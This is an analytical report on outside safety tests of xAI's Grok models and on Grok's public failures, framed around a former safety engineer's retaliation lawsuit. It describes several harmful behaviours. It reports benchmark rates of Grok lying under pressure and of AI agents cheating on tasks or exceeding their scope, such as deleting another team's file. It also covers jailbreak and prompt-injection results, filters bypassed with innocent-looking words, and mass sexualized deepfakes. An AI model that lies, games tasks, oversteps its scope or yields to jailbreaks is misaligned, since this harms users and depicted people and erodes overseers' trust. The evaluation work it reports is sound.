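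SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives separate figures for refusals of weapons requests. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in the company's own biology and chemistry tests. It responded correctly to 97.9 percent of radiological and nuclear requests in a test by Scale AI, Kim's former employer. On StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, it complied with 3.9 percent of requests, compared with 1.5 percent for its predecessor.

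The fall in lying from 43 percent to 1.9 percent is much less impressive than it looks, because the two figures aren't comparable. SpaceXAI made the scoring fairer by no longer counting obvious role-play, like the zoo example, as lying.

The company also wrote that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, although the June framework it cites contains no such thresholds. The card has no figure for political bias, and it leaves out the test of "epistemic bias" listed on the contents page of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. A newer model, Grok 4.7, is already on sale through Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* service.

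### What SpaceX owed its investors

SpaceX had a stronger legal reason to be candid when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. American securities law requires a prospectus to describe the material risks of a business, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. A specific warning about Grok's safety in the prospectus would be better evidence of what managers believed than a favorable score in a model card. A general warning would be weak evidence, since companies routinely warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong. It would also mean little if the prospectus did not name Kim, because he sued only three days before the shares were due to start trading.

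## What outside tests of Grok have found

xAI chose the tests in its model cards and decided which results to publish. Outside testers make their own choices, and several have put the same questions to Grok and its rivals. Their results show how one version of Grok behaved on one set of questions. They can't show why Ba dismissed Kim, who could have been right about every fault in Grok and still have lost his job for another reason. A good result for Grok wouldn't defeat his case either, since California law can protect a reasonable report that turns out to be mistaken.

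Kim reportedly gave his warnings between December 2024 and September 2025. Tests of models from that period can help show whether he had good reason to worry, and later tests can help show whether the faults lasted. The early outside tests begin with Grok 4 in July 2025, so they provide little evidence about the older models xAI had when Kim first warned about weapons in January 2025.

### Grok 4 in July 2025

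On 10 and 11 July 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4, a forum user tested it with dangerous requests and reported the results in *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). By 15 July, xAI seemed to have added keyword filters for some chemical, biological and self-harm queries. The user called the filters rudimentary and found that they stopped none of the methods in the post.

This was one person's informal test, but it is the outside evidence closest to Kim's warning about weapons. Kim says he asked a research lead for stronger tests and refusal training that same month. A filter that reacts to particular words is a poor substitute for such training. In xAI's favor, someone at the company apparently reacted within a week, and the user spoke to a member of the safety staff on 16 July.

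SplxAI, a company that looks for security flaws in AI systems, tested how well Grok 4 resisted injection, in which an attacker adds instructions that conflict with the operator's. Without a system prompt, Grok 4 leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in over 99 percent of attempts. With a strengthened system prompt, it passed 98 percent of the company's separate tests of "business alignment". CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* reported the conclusion that Grok 4 was "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security prompting.

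SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and leaking a company's data is a different problem from explaining how to make a weapon. But its results fit xAI's own account that Grok 4's protection came mostly from the system prompt. Refusals trained into the model don't depend on someone adding the right instructions.

### Antisemitism and racial bias

The largest outside test of prejudice in Grok began before Kim's dismissal and ended after it. Between August and October 2025, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six chatbots. The chats covered anti-Jewish prejudice, anti-Zionism and extremism, according to the ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). The researchers tested each subject with survey questions, open-ended prompts,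 longer conversations, document summaries and images. Human and AI graders judged whether the chatbot recognized a harmful or false theory and argued against it.

Grok came last of six chatbots with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 80, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’*. Grok did very well on the survey questions about Jews and Zionism. It did much worse on less structured tasks and scored zero on 5 of the 15 tests. All the chatbots tended to do best on survey questions and worst on summaries, but the gap was extreme for Grok. Gizmodo gives the versions of the rival models but not of Grok.

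The scoring probably exaggerates Grok's faults. A chatbot loses points if it summarizes a hateful document accurately without adding comment, although some users would want that, and xAI has promoted Grok as lecturing people less. People also disagree about when opposition to Zionism amounts to prejudice, and ADL and Musk have quarreled in public for years. These points don't easily explain Grok's scores of zero, which ADL attributes to answers that "validated rather than countered biased narratives".

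Kim says he found that Grok treats people of different races differently. ADL didn't test for that, but BBQ, a test of social bias, is a closer match. Each BBQ question comes with a short text that mentions two people from different groups. The question might be which of them committed a crime, and the text often doesn't give enough information to tell. The model chooses between the two people and "unknown", and a biased model tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype.

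The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes results on the BBQ benchmark that Stanford University had published by 31 May 2026. Grok 4.3 answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 percent for the Chinese model GLM 5.1, 99 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49 percent for DeepSeek's model.

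Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero, which makes all the figures harder to trust. A model guessing at random among three answers would get about a third of them right, so something other than poor ability must explain the zero. The graders accepted only exact matches, so a model that put the right answer inside a sentence may have got no credit. Gemini's overall score equals the average of its other four results, so whoever calculated it apparently treated the zero as a failed run. The same problem could account for some of the 37 points Grok lost.

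BBQ covers age, gender, religion and other categories besides race. On the fairness part of TrustLLM, another collection of tests, Grok 4.3 scored 0.35 out of 1, and scores for all the models tested ranged from 0.30 to 0.43. These results are consistent with a lasting problem of racial bias but don't establish one. The report Kim says he sent to the legal department in August 2025 is probably much better evidence about the models he worked with.

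### Political bias and misinformation

None of the outside tests described here measures whether Grok leans left or right. The best measurements found of the political bias Kim complained about are xAI's own scores, which were much worse for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 than for Grok 4 in August.

These tests also don't measure how often Grok repeats false claims about the news. The closest measure is the truthfulness part of TrustLLM, which covers errors such as invented facts. Grok 4.3 scored 0.46 on it in May 2026, while its rivals' scores ranged from 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.7.

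Grok 4.3 did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It lied in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 9.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 53.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI reported 43 percent for Grok 4 in 2025, which suggests little progress on honesty if the two sets of testers used similar questions.

The same outside source published a better result for Grok on overconfidence. Testers asked models 2,500 hard academic questions and compared how sure each model claimed to be with how often it was right. A model that is 90 percent sure should be right nine times out of ten. Grok 4.3's error was 42.5 points, the third lowest of eight models and almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but still large. A chatbot that sounds sure when it's wrong can mislead people even if it has no political slant.

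That source is the AI Dashboard of CAIS, which Kim now leads. The Future of Life Institute took the figures from it on 15 May 2026, before Kim's appointment. Hendrycks co-authored the dashboard, so it has links to both sides of the dispute.

### Weapons and other dangerous requests

CAIS's dashboard also includes one of Grok's best results. Its virology test consists of expert-level questions that specialists think a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause harm. Grok 4.3 failed to refuse 43.9 percent of them. Only Claude Opus 4.7, at 42.3 percent, did better. GPT-5.5 failed to refuse 84 percent, and the other five models between 98 and 100 percent.

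Some rivals may be better protected than those figures imply, because their developers use separate filters that a test of the model alone can miss. A failure rate of 43.9 percent is also high for questions that experts chose as dangerous. Even so, about eight months after Kim left, xAI had overtaken most of its competitors on the subject of one of his most serious warnings. Only xAI's internal records could show whether it did so because of people like him or would have done so anyway.

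Results on other kinds of dangerous requests were mixed. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests in 314 categories of risk, from privacy violations to cyberattacks, and measures the share that a model properly refuses. Grok 4.3 scored 0.77 overall, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.70 on the harmful content section, which includes child sexual abuse material, and only the model from the French company Mistral scored lower.

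| Test, spring 2026 | Better score | Grok 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | Higher | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 5th of 8 |
| TrustLLM, fairness | Higher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 | Joint 5th of 8 |
| TrustLLM, truthfulness | Higher | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Joint 5th of 8 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | Lower | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 6th of 8 |
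| Virology questions not refused | Lower | 43.9 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 2nd of 8 |
| AIR-Bench (refusing harmful requests) | Higher | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | Joint 6th of 8 |
| HarmBench (resisting jailbreaks) | Higher | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 4th of 8 |
| Agent Red Teaming (resisting misuse and injection) | Lower | 90.1 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 | 5th of 7 |
| TextQuests (needless harm in text games) | Lower | 3.9 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 1st of 8 |

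Grok also did well in the next major outside test of biological safeguards. In the summer of 2026, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Grok 4.6 on routine research tasks and on dangerous tasks disguised as research. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok refused 59.2 percent of the 46 dangerous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones. It was the only model to score above 50 percent on both, and LatchBio ranked it first on a combined measure.

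Combining the measures makes sense because a model that refused everything would also refuse every dangerous task. LatchBio also found that the other models relied mainly on outside filters, whereas nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning, the kind of protection Kim says he asked xAI to train into Grok.

Even so, the best model tested failed to refuse about four in ten of the dangerous tasks. Grok 4.6 had refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry tests, so those tests must have been much easier. LatchBio used only 46 dangerous tasks, so its figure could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction with a different set of tasks. LatchBio says earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse. xAI apparently improved the model after its release, so its first customers may have used a weaker version.

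In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced feasible attack plans, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) explains that the investigators first had to get around the safeguards. GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its results and gave different platforms different tasks, so the findings can't show whether Grok was worse than the others. They make Kim's concern about weapons look reasonable, although xAI can reply that its competitors had the same problem.

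### Cheating on tasks

Grok's most striking recent test result concerns cheating, a fault that Kim isn't reported to have raised. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan's researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeated the runs, and calculated the share in which the agent cheated.

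*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent. The margins of error are too wide to reliably rank models with similar rates, but they can't explain the 50-point gap between Grok and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

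Cheating here means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, or breaking the rules along the way. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines it similarly, as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules expressly forbid. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the user asked for more free space in shared file storage, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

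When a model cheats on a coding task, it usually harms a user who asked for something harmless. Kim's reported warnings were instead about Grok discriminating against people, misinforming them, or helping someone who meant to do harm. How often a model cheats on coding tasks doesn't show whether it will refuse requests about weapons such as nerve agents.

The result is also too recent to be strong evidence about Kim's time at xAI. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) is dated 21 September 2026, a year after his dismissal, and describes the model as having the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". The cheating rate is a reason to doubt that xAI trains its models carefully in general, but Kim would need evidence from 2025 to show that the training was careless when he complained.

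### Grades for xAI's safety practices

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI itself an overall F, with 0.65 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI ranked seventh of nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ and 2.66 points, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, published in December 2025, had given xAI a D with 1.17 points and ranked it fourth of eight.

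Seven outside experts assigned the July grades, using 37 indicators in six areas. They judged the nine companies against fixed standards, so all of them could have passed. The institute set no weights for the indicators and averaged the experts' grades.

| Area | Main criteria | xAI, Dec 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testers | D | D- | C+ |
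| Current harms | Benchmark results, privacy, incidents, military use | F | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | How the company identifies and handles risks | D+ | D | B- |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling advanced AI | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure; whistleblower protection | D | F | B |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, rules and incidents | C | D | B+ |

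The institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and that no procedure linked failed tests to release decisions. Both criticisms resemble what Kim says about 2025. But the institute relied mainly on public information, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. xAI answered the institute's questionnaire for earlier editions but not for this one, which probably lowered its score.

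Some of xAI's failings were industry-wide. None of the nine companies had run a trial of how much its leading model helps people cause real harm. Such trials are expensive, but they would best settle Kim's worry about biological weapons. In July 2025, while Kim was still at xAI, Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier edition of the index had found no major developer adequately prepared for the risks of advanced AI.

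Ratings of openness show a similar pattern. Stanford CRFM gave xAI no credit for disclosing its main sources of user data for training. But Stanford HAI (2026) reported that disclosure was getting worse across the industry, with the average score on Stanford's transparency index falling from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

xAI's F for governance bears most directly on the lawsuit, because that area includes how a company treats employees who report problems. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Kim sued, so the file it sent to the experts did not contain his lawsuit. Some of them may have read about it before they finished grading.

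## Grok's failures in public use

Grok's best-known failures happened on X, where any user can tag the chatbot's account and get a reply that everyone can read. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In July it praised Hitler, and in late December it began producing enormous numbers of sexualized images of real people. Kim was working at xAI during the first two episodes and had been gone for about three months when the third began.

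### How new instructions change a chatbot overnight

According to xAI, the episodes in May and July came from changes to Grok's system prompt or to the code around it. Such a change takes effect at once, because the developer's software adds the current system prompt to each user's message before sending it to the model. An employee can edit the prompt, or undo an edit, in minutes. Retraining a model takes far longer, and engineers normally test the result before they release it.

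The effects of editing a system prompt are hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are just predicting the next word. A person told to be less politically correct would know that this doesn't mean praising Hitler, but a model has only learned what text tends to go with that phrase, and much of what people online call politically incorrect is bigotry. On X, Grok's input also includes the posts it is answering, so a hateful thread can make its reply more hateful.

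### "White genocide" in May 2025

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up the claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got an answer about white genocide. When a user asked why Grok was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

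Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but xAI largely confirmed Grok's. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI admitted the change had circumvented its review process. The company did not identify the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't mention any consequences for the staff involved. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of pushing for the genocide of white people, but nothing in xAI's reported statement links him to the change.

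xAI reversed the edit and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It soon put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, so this was the second in about three months. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust that month, and xAI did not clarify whether the same edit was responsible.

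None of Kim's reported warnings was about who could edit the prompt. The closest was the undated one about misinformation. His complaints to Ba about bias began around June. The May posts may have prompted them, which would make them a reasonable reaction rather than a prediction.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI changed the instructions again over the 4 July weekend, this time on purpose. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the published prompt now told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly and that users would notice a difference.

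On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the new line the same day. Press accounts don't give the number of posts.

xAI apologized late that Friday for Grok's "horrific behavior", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code", old code that should no longer have been in use. It said this code made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. The update happened at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July, according to Maginative.

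On 12 July, Musk instead blamed the model produced by Grok's initial training. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised that the next foundation model would be much better.

If old code caused the posts, xAI solved the problem by removing it, but if the training data did, another loosely worded instruction could bring out the same material. Both explanations are probably partly right, since a model can't produce Nazi rhetoric it has never learned, and something must have changed that week to bring it out. Kim also says that he found racial discrimination and that Grok's initial training caused it. Musk's post is good public support for his claim about the training, because it came from the head of the company two months before Kim lost his job.

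The promises xAI made in May couldn't have prevented the July change to the prompt, because they were meant to stop employees from editing it without permission, and xAI published the new line itself. Testing the new version on a few hundred provocative posts before release would have been a better precaution, and it would have taken an afternoon. Kim's general complaint that xAI tested too little therefore fits the July episode well. If xAI's test software kept logs, they may show whether anybody ran such a test.

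Kim's lawyers claim that the Hitler posts proved him right, but that can be true only if he gave his warning before the posts appeared. His June complaints to Ba would have come only a few weeks earlier, which is a narrow margin given how vaguely the complaints are dated.

The content of the June warnings matters as much as the date. A model that rates job applicants of every race equally could still praise Hitler when a new instruction makes it less restrained, and one that marks down applicants with certain names for years might never post a slur. If Kim wrote to Ba in June that Grok repeated antisemitic claims too easily, he predicted what happened, but a warning that Grok leaned to one side in American politics would have described a different fault.

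### The sexualized images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok gained the ability to alter photographs in stages, most of them while Kim was at xAI. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. In December 2024, xAI gave Grok its own image model, Aurora. From about April 2025, users could tag Grok's account on X and ask it to edit a picture, and the result appeared publicly in the thread. In July 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which kept people's faces more recognizable in edited pictures.

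The last change came on 23 and 24 December 2025, when xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. Within days, users were using it to undress strangers in pictures. xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A filter that looks for particular words will miss such requests, but one that checks the finished picture has a better chance of catching them, because the picture looks the same however the user asked for it. xAI said it already filtered both requests and results, so its picture filters must have missed a great deal too.

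The companies said they learned of the problem on 28 December. That day Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. Grok is a chatbot, so the apology may have been a generated reply rather than a company statement.

### How many images there were

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, which found that Grok publicly posted about 3 million sexualized images on X between 29 December and 8 January. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and used AI to help classify them, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). They counted 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon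 Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives that estimate, which works out to 190 a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Using the same method, CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so the true figure could be between roughly 18,000 and 28,000 by chance. Classification errors could put it outside that range, since it is hard for both software and people to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. But even if half of the 100 pictures showed adults, Grok would have posted more than a thousand sexualized images of children a day.

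Two other counts used different definitions.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million; about 23,000 of children |
| The New York Times | Nine days around the new year | Estimate for 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

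The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) called its estimate conservative. AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, found that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. None of these totals is a count of victims, because one person can appear in many images, and some images may show invented people or users who altered photographs of themselves. Still, in all three counts, a very large share of what Grok posted around the new year was sexualized.

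The CCDH estimate covers almost exactly the period from when the companies say they learned of the problem to when xAI restricted Grok's account. By that estimate, Grok produced about 270,000 more sexualized images for each day of delay.

### Musk's denial and xAI's restrictions

On 14 January Musk wrote on X that he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok, "literally zero". This is much narrower than a denial of CCDH's findings, because it covers only naked images that Musk knew of. A picture of a child in a transparent bikini is sexualized even though the child is not naked, and the December apology concerned clothed girls.

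xAI's first important restrictions came on 8 January. It blocked Grok's account from making sexualized images of identifiable people, and it limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the rest of Grok, including the separate app and website, on 14 January. Engadget reported later that month that the app was still undressing real people.

AI Forensics provides the best evidence that the restrictions worked. By 13 and 14 January, close to 10 percent of the images it sampled showed people in minimal attire, down from more than half. X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner only that violations had fallen by about half, and gave no starting figure.

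xAI later stopped people without a subscription from making pictures or videos in the app's main image section and added better detection of minors. Complaints continued anyway. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material that was still on the service in June. Hosting old images is a failure of moderation and doesn't show that Grok would still have made new ones. Menin's account of how easily she made a sexualized picture of herself in October is better evidence that the controls on new images remained weak.

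### Canada's findings

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings on 11 June 2026, two days after Kim sued. He found that xAI and X Corp. had broken the country's privacy law for businesses by using people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes, both because they lacked valid consent and because a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. The companies replied that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

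The findings also describe the companies' privacy impact assessments, which are meant to identify a product's risks. X Corp. assessed Aurora but did not update its assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after that model's release. xAI assessed Grok in general and wrote that someone could use it to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Given its safeguards, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk.

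xAI had therefore thought of the danger and badly underestimated it. One of the protections it relied on was a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace and ban abusers. That might deter a lone blackmailer. It is almost useless against a crowd of logged-in users who post the results under their own names. xAI also saw no need for a separate assessment of Grok's account on X, although that account published every picture automatically.

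Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. He can't compel them to do more, because Canadian law doesn't let him issue orders or impose fines (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). He acknowledged the new safeguards but left the case open because the companies had not shown that these worked.

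### What the incidents can prove about Kim

Kim's December 2024 complaint about resources for safety best supports his lawyers' word "prescient", because he says he made it just after xAI released an image generator. The word is fair if he used the image generator as his example, but if he only asked for more staff, he didn't predict this scandal in particular.

| Incident | Kim's closest reported warning | Date of the warning | Did it come first? |
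|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" posts, 14 May 2025 | Misinformation | Not reported | Unknown |
| Antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 | Bias, to Ba | From about June 2025 | Yes, if the date is right |
| Sexualized images, from late December 2025 | Too few resources for safety, to Hendrycks and Ba | December 2024 | Yes, but as far as is known it was general |

Kim was probably right about the resources. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Post published the report in February 2026, four months before Kim sued. Its staffing figure is close to the one in Kim's testimony to the New York City Council, although the two may not count the same jobs.

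The scandal over the "Edit Image" button can't help a jury decide whether Kim warned anyone about such harm. He had left by December, and xAI would presumably have added the button whether or not he had once objected to something like it.

The scandal is even weaker evidence of why Ba dismissed him in September, because it didn't happen until December. Ba may have been reacting to a warning about it, but then the evidence would be the warning and Ba's response.

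Grok's later failures could still help Kim a little with a jury, because jurors who know about them will find it easier to believe that a sensible engineer was worried. But jurors are supposed to judge him by what he knew in 2025. California judges can also exclude evidence whose power to inflame a jury far outweighs its value as proof, and xAI has an obvious argument for excluding sexualized images of children from a dispute about racial bias and weapons.

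The Canadian findings about paperwork would be more useful to Kim than the images. X Corp. failed to update its assessment for Grok Imagine in July 2025, when Kim still worked at its sister company and, he says, was pressing for more testing. That failure is evidence of how the Musk companies treated risk before the scandal, which a jury can understand without hindsight.

### Investigations in Britain, the EU and California

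Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, it welcomed X's new restrictions but continued the case (Ofcom, 2026). In its latest update, dated 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

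Ofcom has for now stopped examining X's separate duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but this had little to do with Grok, and X corrected it. Ofcom has not yet issued even a provisional finding on the images, but it promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

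Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that British law also limits what Ofcom can do about chatbots that operate outside a social network. Ofcom is therefore investigating X, and a finding against X would not necessarily show much about the standalone Grok app or the engineers who trained the model.

The EU's investigation also concerns X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced it on 26 January. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and report to the Commission before adding a feature that would have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X met these requirements for Grok.

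Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, makes a strong case that X should have assessed Grok's risks and did not. None of the reports assesses Grok. One rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", much as xAI rated sexualized deepfakes in its own assessment. X could argue that Grok is a separate service from another company, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have covered it. That seems right at least for the Grok account that posts its pictures directly into X's threads. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

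She also cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If the prosecutors are right, that would weaken Kim's portrayal of Musk as the man who wanted Grok properly tested.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating whether the images violated state law. No outcome has been reported.

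### The deepfake lawsuits

Four people who say Grok made sexualized images of them are suing xAI in federal court in San José and want to represent other victims in a class action. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes their allegations. One woman says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. Another plaintiff says Grok made at least six sexualized images in two days, and a man says he found two the day after he posted a shirtless picture. All three say they reported the images to X.

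The fourth plaintiff says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor so that the two of them appeared to have just had sex. He did not share the pictures on X, and she learned of them after his arrest on charges related to child sexual abuse material. Unlike the other plaintiffs' allegations, hers concern what Grok will make in private, where no other user can see a picture and report it.

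The judge, P. Casey Pitts, has let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms and has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. He has not decided whether xAI is liable. The plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain xAI's records on safety staff and testing in 2025. Kim's lawyers need the same records, but courts often restrict the use of such documents in other cases.

Vergnolle also mentions an accusation that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The Guardian reported the accusation in September 2026 in its coverage of a lawsuit. If true, this would be a fault in how xAI built the model, which is much closer to Kim's work than the filters on X are. Kim is not reported to have warned about it.

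### The EU ban on nudification

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but it took effect too late to apply to the images of the previous winter. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

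*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a general chatbot like Grok can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as software that detects abuse. It is hard to build consent into those safeguards because a chatbot cannot reliably check who is in a photograph or what that person has agreed to. The safest course for xAI is to have Grok refuse all requests to nudify real people, even when users say the picture is of themselves.

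National authorities have to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had yet to enforce its existing ones. But the ban applies to the AI system itself, so it also covers pictures that a user makes in the Grok app and never posts on X.

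## Other AI staff who raised safety concerns

A former colleague who heard Ba refuse a safety request could help Kim more than any test of Grok, but the press accounts don't name one. Other people who worked for Musk's companies have complained about safety or gone to court, and so have staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some resigned in protest, which isn't retaliation. Those who lost their jobs after objecting are closer to Kim's position.

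### Former xAI employees

By early 2026, half of xAI's founders had left. Musk wrote on X that some people had left in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarizes a different account that two former employees gave The Verge. One said many people at xAI had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and its lack of safety standards. The same person called safety a "dead org at xAI", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

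Both accounts support Kim's complaint that xAI neglected safety, but the second contradicts what he says about who was responsible. Kim says Musk ordered proper testing and Ba ignored him. If Musk was pushing for fewer restrictions, Ba was doing what Musk wanted. Kim could still win, because his retaliation claim doesn't depend on Ba having defied Musk. But he would find it harder to argue that he was only carrying out company policy.

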